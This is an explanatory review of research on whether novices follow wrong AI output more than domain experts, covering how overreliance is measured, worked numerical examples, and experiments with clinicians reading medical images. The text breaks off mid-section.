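# Do novices overrely on AI output more than domain experts?

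## What counts as overreliance, and how is it measured?

Overreliance means following an AI system's output when it is wrong. Underreliance means rejecting or ignoring output that is right. Both problems predate chatbots. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, use the term "automation bias" for favouring a machine's suggestion over evidence that contradicts it. AI systems now advise both trained professionals and beginners, who may handle wrong answers differently.

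Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed data from a colonoscopy experiment with ten expert endoscopists, each with at least five years of practice, and eleven non-experts, each with fewer than 500 colonoscopies. All of them diagnosed the same 504 growths from video clips, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI system's diagnosis, which was right for about 79% of the growths. If the system mislabelled an adenoma, a type of growth that can turn into cancer, as a non-adenoma, a non-expert who had suspected an adenoma might switch to the system's diagnosis, while an expert might stick with "adenoma".

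The non-expert has overrelied. It is harder to tell from one clip whether the expert has shown any skill. The expert may have recognised the mistake, or may simply reject most of the system's suggestions, in which case they will also reject correct diagnoses on later clips.

### The four outcomes

To tell skill from habit, a researcher needs many cases and a count of how often each of four things happens.

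| | User follows the output | User does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| AI output is right | Correct acceptance | Underreliance |
| AI output is wrong | Overreliance | Correct rejection |

Deference is a user's tendency to follow AI output, whether it is right or wrong. It is the share of cases that fall in the left-hand column. Discrimination is how well the user tells right output from wrong, regardless of how often they follow it. A user who follows 90% of right outputs and 90% of wrong ones is highly deferential and does not discriminate at all.

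How often people follow an AI is a poor guide to how accurate their decisions are. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example in which the AI is right two times in three and people follow it two times in three. Their accuracy is 100% if they override only the wrong outputs, but 33.3% if they override only right ones.

People can also follow advice more without getting better at choosing which advice to follow. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with help from a system that was right 75% of the time. The system assessed each car once from photographs and once from its specifications, and some participants could see whether the two assessments agreed. Seeing them agree made people follow the advice more, although the system was no more accurate in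 those cases, and participants got no better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice.

The count only works when there is a known right answer, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out that there may be none for personal and moral advice. It also measures behaviour, not trust. The same paper notes from earlier research that people may accept advice despite reservations about the system that gives it. Some researchers also require more than a wrong final answer to call it overreliance. In *Trust and reliance on AI*, Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024) reserve the word for following advice against both the available information and one's own assessment, which is close to automation bias.

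### Who counts as a novice, and what counts as a gain

A novice has little or no training in the field of the task, while a domain expert has training and practice in it. Studies draw the line between them in very different places. The non-experts in the colonoscopy research were doctors. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, sorted people by how expert they felt, without checking their credentials. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises researchers to measure experience with AI tools separately from domain expertise, because an expert such as a virologist may never have used a chatbot, while a novice may use one all day.

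Wolczynski and colleagues also give the usual summary of earlier research, that experts discount even superior advice while novices follow poor advice without enough scrutiny. This summary combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other: that novices follow AI more than experts do, and that they are worse at telling its good output from its bad.

Researchers commonly use several measures to compare novices with experts. Unaided accuracy is how often a person is right without AI, and assisted accuracy is how often they are right with AI available. The model-alone score is the AI system's score on the same task with no human user. Uplift is how much better people perform with AI access than a comparison group with other resources, usually the internet. An uplift trial is an experiment that compares people with and without AI access on tasks related to a possible misuse,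 such as work with dangerous viruses. Organizations use the term "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines* reports that RAND counts any improvement in human performance from AI access as uplift, that the UK AI Safety Institute ties the term to harmful tasks, and that OpenAI has used it for differences between successive model versions.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with language models scored 0.277 on a virology test and novices with only the internet scored 0.051, an uplift of about 23 percentage points. The lower score also illustrates a floor effect. A group that starts at 5% can lose at most five points, so overreliance on bad output can be widespread and barely lower its average. Researchers who run these trials have concerns that loosely correspond to underreliance and overreliance. Many of those interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)*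 (2025) said that participants with AI access often use it less than researchers expect, and some said that participants may also overuse it, for example by forgetting that they can search the web as well.

### Agreement is not following

Researchers commonly count how often people's final answers match right and wrong AI advice. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) object mainly that this count doesn't separate people who followed the advice from people who reached the same answer on their own. If a doctor and an AI system both say "adenoma", for example, the doctor may have taken the system's word or seen the adenoma unaided.

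The objection is serious for comparisons between novices and experts, because novices are more likely to make the same error as the AI by coincidence. For example, on a task with two possible answers, a novice might be right 55% of the time unaided and an expert 80%, and both might abandon a correct answer 30% of the time when the AI wrongly contradicts them. They would be equally easy to mislead. Yet when the AI is wrong, the novice would end up sharing its error in 61.5% of cases (the 45% in which the novice was already wrong, plus 30% of the remaining 55%), and the expert in only 44%. A researcher who looked only at final answers would report a 17.5-point gap in overreliance that came entirely from what the two people knew beforehand.

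Better designs therefore record an answer before the advice and another after it. Psychologists call this a judge-advisor system, with the human as judge. In a trial from *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), the participant reads a profile of a person, makes a yes-or-no prediction about them and rates their own confidence. The participant then sees the AI's prediction with an explanation, and has to pick out the features the explanation highlighted to show they have read it. Finally, they make a second prediction and rate their confidence again.

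With each of the three answers either right or wrong, a trial can go eight ways. Schemmer and colleagues discard the four in which the person's first answer already matches the advice, because nobody can observe following there. Two ratios cover the rest:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) takes the trials in which the person was wrong at first and the advice was right. It is the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
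- Relative self-reliance (RSR) takes the trials in which the person was right at first and the advice was wrong. It is the share in which the person held firm.

A perfect user scores 1 on both. This approach defines overreliance more narrowly, as a user giving up a right answer for a wrong one. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the same definition.

Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures on people who had to spot fake hotel reviews, choosing reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them. Among the 100 participants who saw advice without explanations, RSR was 71.87% and RAIR was 29.59%. The researchers took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But participants kept their own answer 72% of the time when the advice was wrong and 70% when it was right, so they seem to have mostly stuck with their own answers whatever the quality of the advice.

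The before-and-after design has become standard. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance by behaviour, and 20 of them recorded participants' answers before showing them the AI's advice. But 20 of the 22 also used lay people or crowd workers, so this literature has measured novices with some care but has seldom compared them with experts. According to *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), earlier research found that people follow wrong advice less once they have committed to an answer. Someone who opens a chatbot with no answer in mind has made no such commitment, so before-and-after experiments probably understate how often that person follows wrong advice.

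### From following to accuracy

How much does overreliance cost? That depends on how good the AI is and on what the user would have answered without it. Let *p* be the AI's accuracy, which is also the model-alone score. Let *a_R* be the rate at which the user follows right output and *a_W* the rate at which he or she follows wrong output. Let *h_R* and *h_W* be the user's own accuracy, on the items where the AI is right and wrong respectively, when not following. Assisted accuracy is then

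*A* = *p*[*a_R* + (1 − *a_R*)*h_R*] + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a_W*)*h_W*

The first part covers items on which the AI is right. The user can answer these correctly by following the AI or by declining its output and working out the answer alone. The second part covers items on which the AI is wrong, which the user can answer correctly only by declining the output and working out the right answer alone. Berger and colleagues use an equivalent formula in which the user's own accuracy is the same on both kinds of item. They assume that people never abandon their own answer when the AI gives the same one.

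The hotel-review experiment, where *p* was 0.5 and unaided accuracy was 55.5%, allows a rough check of the formula. The rates of following advice, calculated from RAIR and RSR, were 29.6% for right advice and 28.1% for wrong advice. With these values, the formula predicts that advice lowers accuracy by about 1.2 percentage points, compared with an actual drop of 1.56.

When does a person with AI beat the AI alone? The model-alone score is *p*, so *A* must exceed *p*. On items where the AI is right, the user falls short of a perfect score by *p*(1 − *a_R*)(1 − *h_R*), the cases in which he or she turns down a right output and then gets the answer wrong. Whatever the user rescues from the AI's errors has to outweigh that:

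(1 − *p*)(1 − *a_W*)*h_W* > *p*(1 − *a_R*)(1 − *h_R*)

An invented example shows how much this can differ between two people. For simplicity, each person's own accuracy *h* is the same on every kind of item and equals their unaided accuracy.

| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Follows right output (*a_R*) | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Follows wrong output (*a_W*) | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Unaided accuracy (*h*) | 0.3 | 0.7 |
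| Assisted accuracy when *p* = 0.8 | 0.762 | 0.826 |
| Change from unaided | +46 points | +13 points |
| Assisted accuracy when *p* = 0.4 | 0.426 | 0.658 |
| Change from unaided | +13 points | −4 points |

With the better AI, which is 80% accurate, the novice's accuracy rises 46 percentage points to 76.2%, and the expert's rises 13 points to 82.6%. The novice gains more but still does worse than the AI alone, because correcting its errors adds only 1.8 points while rejecting its correct answers loses 5.6. The expert does better than the AI alone, adding 9.8 points through corrections and losing 7.2 through wrong rejections.

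The novice still gains from the weaker AI, because it is right 40% of the time and the novice alone is right only 30% of the time. The expert loses 4 points. Both now outscore the AI alone, though its low accuracy makes that easy.

The change from unaided accuracy also splits into a gain and a loss. Right output adds *p* × *a_R* × (1 − *h*), since it helps only where the user would have been wrong. Wrong output subtracts (1 − *p*) × *a_W* × *h*, since it hurts only where the user would have been right. At *p* = 0.8, the loss is 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.3 for the novice and 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.7 for the expert, or 4.2 percentage points for both. The novice follows wrong output more than twice as often but loses the same amount of accuracy, because the novice would have had fewer right answers unaided. This holds for a task that ends in a single answer. In a task with many steps, one accepted error can make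 later steps wrong too.

### Separating discrimination from readiness to follow

The novice in the example follows more of everything. Is he or she also worse at telling right output from wrong? Comparing 0.9 and 0.7 with 0.7 and 0.3 by eye does not settle it, because rates near the top of the scale have less room to differ. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as picking out a faint tone from noise, provides two separate measures. Berger and colleagues apply them to advice like this:

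*d′* = *z*(*a_R*) − *z*(*a_W*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*a_R*) + *z*(*a_W*)]

The function *z* converts a proportion into a distance along a bell curve, in standard deviations. *d′* measures discrimination, with zero meaning none. *c* measures readiness to follow. A negative value means the user leans towards accepting, and a positive value means the user leans towards rejecting. The invented novice has a *d′* of about 0.76 and a *c* of −0.90, while the expert has a *d′* of about 1.05 and a *c* of zero. Both claims about novices are true in this example, but the difference in discrimination is modest and the difference in readiness to follow is large. The hotel-review participants have a *d′* of only about 0.04.

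The two measures call for different remedies, and the obvious remedy can lower accuracy. Training the novice to follow the AI exactly as the expert does, accepting 70% of right output and 30% of wrong output, would improve discrimination. But with an AI accuracy of 0.8, the novice's assisted accuracy would fall from 0.762 to 0.674, because the novice would reject more right answers and often couldn't answer correctly alone. At their current level of discrimination, the novice would do best to accept practically everything, for an accuracy of about 0.80. The expert would also do best to accept somewhat more than now, about 85% of right output and half of wrong output, for an accuracy of about 0.835.

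In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) use this kind of case to criticize the ordinary definition. Of every 100 questions, the novice gets about 24 wrong. Fourteen of those errors come from accepting wrong output and fewer than six from rejecting right output, so a simple count suggests overreliance. Yet the novice would score higher by following the AI more often. Guo and colleagues propose to measure reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from one's own, and to call it overreliance only when that probability exceeds that of a rational person with the same information. They then divide a user's shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too much or too little overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it the right amount but on the wrong items.

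Their definition is the better guide to whether a user is behaving sensibly, but to apply it, researchers must establish what a rational user could have inferred from each case, and most studies cannot do that. Anyone with an answer key can apply the plain definition, which is following output that is wrong. It does not measure whether the user was foolish to follow that output.

In some studies, real users lean towards their own opinion, unlike the invented novice. Across ten datasets, from skin cancer to deepfakes, Berger and colleagues found that people who disagreed with the AI adopted its advice in only 34% of cases when it was right and rejected it in 80% of cases when it was wrong. Those rates give a *d′* of about 0.43 and a *c* of about +0.63, which indicate weak discrimination between right and wrong advice and a clear lean towards one's own opinion. The researchers found no systematic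 differences in how people with high and low unaided accuracy took advice. However, they compared skill within each dataset, so a low performer could still be a domain expert, such as a less accurate dermatologist.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, come closer to separating the two claims. They asked 290 people to judge whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme, with or without help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Designs in which the AI recommended an answer made people more inclined to say yes. Knowledge of the task predicted a higher *d′* but had no effect on *c*, so better-informed participants were more accurate at detecting themes and just as easily swayed. However, someone may be good at detecting themes, which is what *d′* measures here, and still be poor at noticing when an AI is wrong. The participants were also all lay people, though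 some knew more than others.

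## Why might a novice follow wrong output more often than an expert?

Novices are wrong more often than experts, so they have good reason to defer to AI somewhat more, even though this means accepting more of its errors along with its right answers. It helps to work out how much deference is sensible before asking what goes wrong in a novice's judgement.

### How much weight does the AI's answer deserve?

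Suppose again that a novice is right 55% of the time on questions with two possible answers and an expert 80%, and that both use an AI that is right 70% of the time. They know these figures, their errors are unrelated to the AI's, and nothing about a particular question hints at who is right. When a person with accuracy *h* and an AI with accuracy *p* give different answers, exactly one of them is right. The chance that it is the AI is

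*p*(1 − *h*) / [*p*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *p*)]

The AI is right in 66% of its disagreements with the novice and 37% of its disagreements with the expert, so the novice should always switch to the AI's answer when they disagree and the expert never should. Weighting each answer by the logarithm of its odds of being right gives the same result. The weights are 0.85 for the AI, 0.20 for the novice and 1.39 for the expert, so the AI's answer should count about four times as much as the novice's but only about 60% as much as the expert's.

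Neither person is making a mistake. The novice's accuracy rises from 55% to 70%, and the expert's stays at 80%. But the novice abandons every right answer the AI contradicts and the expert abandons none, so a researcher would record an overreliance rate of 100% for the novice and 0% for the expert. Even the largest possible gap in overreliance therefore doesn't show that novices are using AI badly.

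The same logic applies when the answer is a number. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues, 2022) uses a standard measure called the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the advice divided by the distance between the advice and their first answer. If the person's errors and the AI's are independent and unbiased, a novice whose typical error is twice the AI's should move 80% of the way to the advice, and an expert whose typical error is half the AI's should move 20%.

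Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) note in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* that earlier research found people usually move only about a third of the way towards another person's advice. That would be right for someone whose adviser's errors are typically 1.4 times as large as their own. A novice can therefore move further than an expert and still not move far enough. The average also combines two decisions. Vodrahalli and colleagues concluded that people first decide whether to use advice at all, and then how much to change their answer. Novices and experts could differ in either decision.

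Real users rarely know how accurate they or the AI are, and questions differ in ways that can suggest whether the user or the AI is right. Researchers have proposed several reasons why novices might follow wrong output more than this calculation justifies.

### The novice has no answer to compare

The calculation assumes that the person has their own answer. A novice may not have one, and then weight of advice can't be computed. If lacking an answer is the main problem, novices should follow right and wrong output at similarly high rates, and the gap with experts should shrink on questions where novices already have an answer.

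The experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues resemble this situation. Across five studies, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their language model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. In one study, participants without AI declined to answer 44% of the time, while those who could consult the AI's wrong answers declined 3% of the time. Across the conditions in which participants were not paid for correct answers, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2%. Confidence rose from about 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale where the researchers also measured it.

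The fall in accuracy understates the damage, because accuracy scores count "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. In the third study, without money at stake, people without AI declined 32% of the questions, got 28% right and got 40% wrong. People with AI declined 2%, got 11% right and got 87% wrong. "I don't know" is often the best response for someone who lacks the knowledge, and the AI's answer nearly eliminated that response.

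Paying participants for accuracy helped a little. When they gained ten cents for a right answer and lost ten for a wrong one, with a reminder at every question, those with AI declined 8% of the time instead of 2%, and their accuracy rose from 11% to 16%. They also asked for advice less often. In a further study, the advice appeared unprompted, and the results were similar.

Accuracy fell by 18 points, so some participants must have given up answers that they knew or could have reached. Having no answer therefore can't fully explain why people followed the AI. People used to better systems also had some reason to expect good answers, since several stronger models often answered most of these questions correctly. The experiments show what people without the relevant knowledge do with bad advice, but they had no expert group, so they don't show whether someone who knew the films well would have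 done better.

People can also lack an answer because they never tried to form one. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an earlier study in which 77 people worked with a chatbot that researchers had altered to include plausible misinformation. People who overrelied heavily tended to skip understanding the task and to copy whole paragraphs, while those who overrelied little read the task carefully. An expert in a hurry could behave like the heavy overreliers.

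### The novice cannot see the error

A trained person may notice that a drug dose is ten times too high when a novice would not. This explanation predicts that novices will accept wrong output more often than experts do, but not right output, because they are worse at telling the two apart. The gap should be widest for errors that are obvious to someone with training. It should disappear for errors that can't be detected from the output itself, such as a misremembered film detail, unless the expert happens to know the answer.

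*Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) argues that a beginner in machine learning may be unable to ask good questions, pick out the relevant results or verify them. The paper draws this argument from earlier research to justify studying novices, so the argument gives a reason to expect a gap between novices and experts but doesn't measure one.

Knowledge also helps only if the person uses it to check the output. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked 200 American adults to plan events such as a dinner party and a camping trip. Participants could request a plan written by ChatGPT, from which the researchers had removed a key step. Those who took the advice wrote more detailed plans but checked the AI's plan poorly and missed important information. Most adults know roughly how to hold a dinner party, so they probably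 didn't miss it out of ignorance.

### The novice judges how the answer reads

Someone who can't judge an answer's content may go by how well it is written. Language models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so fluency is a poor guide to correctness. If novices rely on fluency, polishing an answer should make them accept it more often, whether or not it is right, and should affect them more than it affects experts.

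Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that fluency may explain their results, but they did not vary fluency. They also suggest that people may simply have trusted the AI, or that having an answer available may have made it feel easier to commit to one.

Experts respond to surface features too. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians who had the wrong answer adopted right advice 77% of the time when it had a supporting citation and 34% of the time when it didn't. But physicians who had the right answer also adopted wrong advice more often when it had a supporting citation, 65% of the time against 8%. In signal detection terms, when advice had a supporting citation, physicians shifted from reluctance to readiness to follow it (*c* moved from about +0.91 to −0.56) and were worse at telling right advice from wrong (*d′* fell from about 1.0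 to 0.35). The citation may not have caused all of this, because the physicians themselves judged whether a source supported the answer, and those who already found the answer convincing may have been more likely to decide that it did.

### The novice misjudges their own competence

How much weight people should give advice depends on their own accuracy, so novices who underrate their accuracy will follow too much advice. Unlike the other explanations, this one can also predict underreliance, because novices who overrate their accuracy will follow too little.

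People also need to know which of their own answers to trust. Suppose the expert who is right 80% of the time is right on 95% of familiar cases, which make up 60% of the total, and on 57.5% of the rest. If the expert can tell which cases are which, they can keep their own answers on the familiar ones and take the AI's on the others. With the 70% AI, this raises accuracy from 80% to 85%. Suppose the novice is right on 75% of familiar cases, which make up a fifth of the total, and guesses on the rest. The same strategy gives the novice 71%, only one point more than following the AI every time. Guo and colleagues call this kind of gain the value of rational complementation, meaning how much a rational person can add to the better of the human's and the AI's separate scores by using information about each case. In this example, a novice has little to gain from rejecting some of the AI's answers,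 even if they know exactly which of their own to trust.

The clearest evidence that beliefs about competence matter comes from the experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues, which tested what happens when an AI sometimes withholds advice. Its 455 participants made eight personal-finance decisions, each with four or five options, two of which were good. The AI advised one group on every decision and gave the other group no advice on two of the middle decisions. The researchers classed the 115 people who rated their own financial skill highest as perceived experts.

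When the AI always gave advice, perceived experts accepted 38% of its recommendations on the last two decisions, while everyone else accepted 73%. Before seeing the advice, the two groups had chosen a good option at nearly the same rate, 65% and 61%. People with such similar accuracy should give the AI similar weight, so the 35-point gap reflects what they believed about themselves rather than rational weighting. After advice, the perceived experts were right 78% of the time and the others 90%.

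Withholding some advice narrowed the gap to 53% against 68%. Perceived experts who received constant advice became less willing to accept it as the session went on. Those with the selective AI did not, and they also reported less mental effort in dealing with its advice, which the researchers think is part of the reason. Perceived expertise predicted who responded to the selective AI in this way, but measured accuracy did not.

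This experiment could measure deference but not overreliance, because the AI always recommended a good option. The self-described non-experts were right to accept its recommendations so often, but the same habit could have hurt them with a worse AI.

Using AI can also make people misjudge their own competence. In a second experiment, Colombatto and colleagues randomly gave some of 300 participants AI advice, and those who received it became more confident in both the AI and themselves. The film-question participants also became much more confident, even though they got far fewer answers right. A novice who starts with sensible doubts may lose them after a few exchanges that seem to go well.

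### What kind of expertise?

"Expert" can refer to several traits that usually, but not always, occur together. Domain knowledge lets a person reach their own answer and spot errors. Years of practice add to that knowledge if practitioners find out when they were wrong, but Wolczynski and colleagues note that physicians often don't learn how their diagnoses turned out. Practice can therefore make people more confident without making them more accurate. General ability may help a person notice contradictions in any field. Perceived expertise mainly affects how willing people are to follow AI output, and experience with AI may teach them where it fails.

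Training can affect how often people follow wrong output, even when their unaided skill is similar. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) compared how well trained tutors and online participants judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Both groups were right about 70% of the time unaided. Wrong AI labels raised the tutors' error rate by about 14 percentage points and the other participants' by about 22, compared with seeing no label.

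*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), the best-known study of experience with AI, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tails, received a suggestion from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers also scored each person's knowledge of, familiarity with and experience of AI. People with the lowest scores changed their answer after AI advice an estimated 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% for people with somewhat higher scores and fell to 16% for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a form of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident, in this case in the AI.

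The curve is limited evidence about overreliance because it counts changes after right and wrong suggestions together, so it tracks deference. The top of the scale also represents few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 respondents correctly answered both questions testing their knowledge of AI. The scale measures knowledge of AI, not of aircraft. Skill at the task had its own effect. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answer after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores, a difference in the direction that rational weighting predicts. Among people who did poorly in practice, the share of changes that corrected an error instead of introducing one rose from about 50% to nearly 70% with more AI background, which hints that this background helps people tell right advice from wrong.

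In 2025 the same researchers and a colleague gave the task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In easy rounds where the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjustment for other differences. This probably understates the gap in susceptibility, because the cadets had scored 77% in practice against the public's 52%, and so would more often have started with a right answer that they could abandon for the AI's wrong one.

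Kahn and colleagues also report that the two groups rejected right advice about equally often, in 44% and 45% of trials. But those counts appear to cover every easy round with AI advice, including rounds in which the participant was already right, so they are a poor measure of underreliance. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser, human or AI, as extensively tested rather than untested. That description made little difference to the matched public.

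The cadets' much greater knowledge of AI does not appear to explain why they resisted wrong advice more than the public did. Once the researchers accounted for who was a cadet, neither AI background nor practice scores significantly predicted who followed wrong advice. The difference could come from military training, the academy's selection of able students, greater effort, or the three years between the surveys, during which chatbots and their mistakes became familiar to almost everyone.

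## When image-reading AI is wrong, are less experienced clinicians misled more?

Medical imaging allows a closer comparison of novices and experts than the aircraft task does. Radiologists train in recognised stages, and researchers who know the correct reading of an image can attach a wrong suggestion to it and see who follows it. In most such experiments, less experienced readers followed wrong suggestions more than experienced ones did. But most of the experiments are small, and several have no comparison with readers working without suggestions. The "novices" are also students or doctors, who know far more than a lay person.

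### Planted errors in mammograms

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting a category for each image, but the system was simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, giving the radiologists a reason to trust it. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong.

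| Radiologists | Accuracy with a right suggestion | Accuracy with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists did about equally well when the AI's suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, even very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the images right, and inexperienced ones got only a fifth. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow suggestions that overstated how suspicious an image was.

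Each reader's two scores in the table come from different mammograms, and the 12 with wrong suggestions may have been harder. Nobody read the images without suggestions either, a limitation the researchers acknowledged, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging. The table therefore does not establish a fall from 79.7% to 19.8%, although *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes it that way.

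Without that comparison, the experiment can't separate how often readers follow the AI from how well they tell its right suggestions from its wrong ones. Suppose that inexperienced readers would have been right 49% of the time alone and very experienced readers 72%. The scores in the table could then arise if inexperienced readers followed 60% of suggestions and very experienced readers followed 37%, with neither group better than chance at telling which suggestions were right.

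Now suppose the unaided figures were 40% and 60%. The same scores would mean that inexperienced readers followed 66% of right suggestions and about half of wrong ones, while very experienced readers followed 56% and 24%. In that case the experts would also have been better at spotting errors. Both assumptions are believable. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten doctors training to be radiologists chose the same category as an expert panel 46.6% of the time without AI, though on different images.

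### Aneurysm scans read with and without AI

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) includes the comparison that the mammography experiment lacks. Nine radiologists searched 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst. Three were residents with 6 to 12 months in neuroradiology, three were qualified radiologists, and three were qualified neuroradiologists. Each radiologist read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with a commercial AI product and once without. The software had raised at least one false alarm on half of the scans, for example by marking a harmless loop in a blood vessel.

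The readers rated each stretch of artery from 1 (certainly no aneurysm) to 4 (certainly an aneurysm). Without seeing the AI's marks, the residents gave a 1 to 63.3% of the places the software had wrongly marked. When they could see the marks, they gave a 1 to only 23.3%. Among the qualified radiologists, the share fell from 60.0% to 46.7%, a drop that could be due to chance, and among the neuroradiologists it stayed at 63.3%. With the marks, the residents recommended a follow-up MRI scan in 21 of their 30 readings of false alarms, up from 9 without the marks, while the neuroradiologists' count fell from 8 to 6.

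Without the software, all three groups were about equally sure that these places were harmless, so the residents' larger shift reflects the software's influence rather than a difference in their unaided judgment.

This evidence is still weak. With three readers in each group, one suggestible resident could account for much of the change, and a move from "certainly no aneurysm" to "likely no aneurysm" doesn't change the diagnosis. The residents' specificity on final diagnoses (the share of aneurysm-free patients they correctly cleared) did fall from 81% to 66%, but with so few readings, a drop of that size could be chance. All of the software's errors were false alarms, so we can't tell from this experiment how residents and specialists respond when it misses an aneurysm.

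### Deference or poor discrimination?

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) tested readers with both right and wrong AI output. The participants were 54 student radiographers, many in their first year, and 40 qualified radiographers, the professionals who take X-rays. Each looked at three examinations of an arm or hand, drawn from a pool of 21, and said whether anything was wrong. They then saw a heat map of the parts of the image that most influenced the AI, followed by its diagnosis and stated confidence. The AI, which the researchers had trained themselves, was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations.

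When the AI was wrong, the students' accuracy fell by 9.6 percentage points (from 59.0% to 49.4%) and the radiographers' fell by 4.3 points (from 68.6% to 64.3%). When the AI was right, the students gained 13.0 points and the radiographers 14.7. The students therefore lost more from its errors without gaining more from its correct answers.

These net changes allow a rough estimate of how well each group told right output from wrong. The students corrected about 23% of their errors when the output was right and gave up about 16% of their right answers when it was wrong. For the radiographers, the figures are 30% and 6%. In signal detection terms, *d′* is about 0.25 for the students and 1.0 for the radiographers, while *c*, which reflects how readily they followed the output, is similar for both (+0.86 and +1.03). Both groups mostly kept their own answers, but the radiographers were better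 at choosing when to switch.

The students did report changing their minds more often because of the AI's diagnosis, 32.7% of the time compared with 19.3% for the radiographers. If they switched more often but gained no more from correct output than the radiographers, many of those changes can't have helped them.

This estimate rests on very few decisions, though. Students gave 53 answers after the AI's wrong diagnoses and radiographers gave 39, and the accuracy differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Participants' first judgements were also about single images and their last about whole examinations, so part of each change may come from seeing more of the patient's X-rays. Many participants used their phones, whose screens are poorly suited to finding hairline fractures.

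An experiment published in October 2026 also suggests that training helps clinicians tell accurate AI output from inaccurate output. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented breast cases. Each case came with an AI estimate of the chance of cancer and an interpretation. The estimate was either roughly right or off by at least 33 percentage points. Ten residents were in their first three years. The other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had all completed a breast imaging rotation.

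Early-stage residents chose the correct next step for the patient, such as a biopsy, 77.3% of the time when the AI's estimate was right and 45.3% of the time when it was wrong. Advanced residents' accuracy barely changed, from 90.7% to 89.3%. The contrast was sharpest for cancers that the AI called low-risk, where early-stage residents' accuracy was 48%, compared with 92% when the AI was right. Advanced residents did slightly better on cancers when the AI was wrong, 96% against 88%, probably by chance.

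Again, no group worked without AI. But the researchers made two versions of every case and randomly assigned residents to one, so the wrong estimates did not go to harder cases, as they may have in the mammography experiment. They also asked residents to rate their confidence in each estimate from 1 to 5. Advanced residents gave right estimates a median rating of 5 and wrong ones a median of 1. Early-stage residents gave them medians of 4 and 3. The early-stage residents had some sense that the wrong estimates were worse, but not enough to avoid being misled.

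The task made the errors unusually easy for a trained reader to catch. Residents read written descriptions of the images rather than the images themselves, so anyone who knew what the descriptions implied could see that the estimate contradicted them. In ordinary scan reading, the evidence against a wrong suggestion may be a faint shadow that even an experienced radiologist overlooks.

### Experts are misled too

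Earlier experiments found a weaker link between expertise and being misled. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often read such X-rays but have less training in reading them. Six X-rays came with correct advice and two with incorrect advice. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI.

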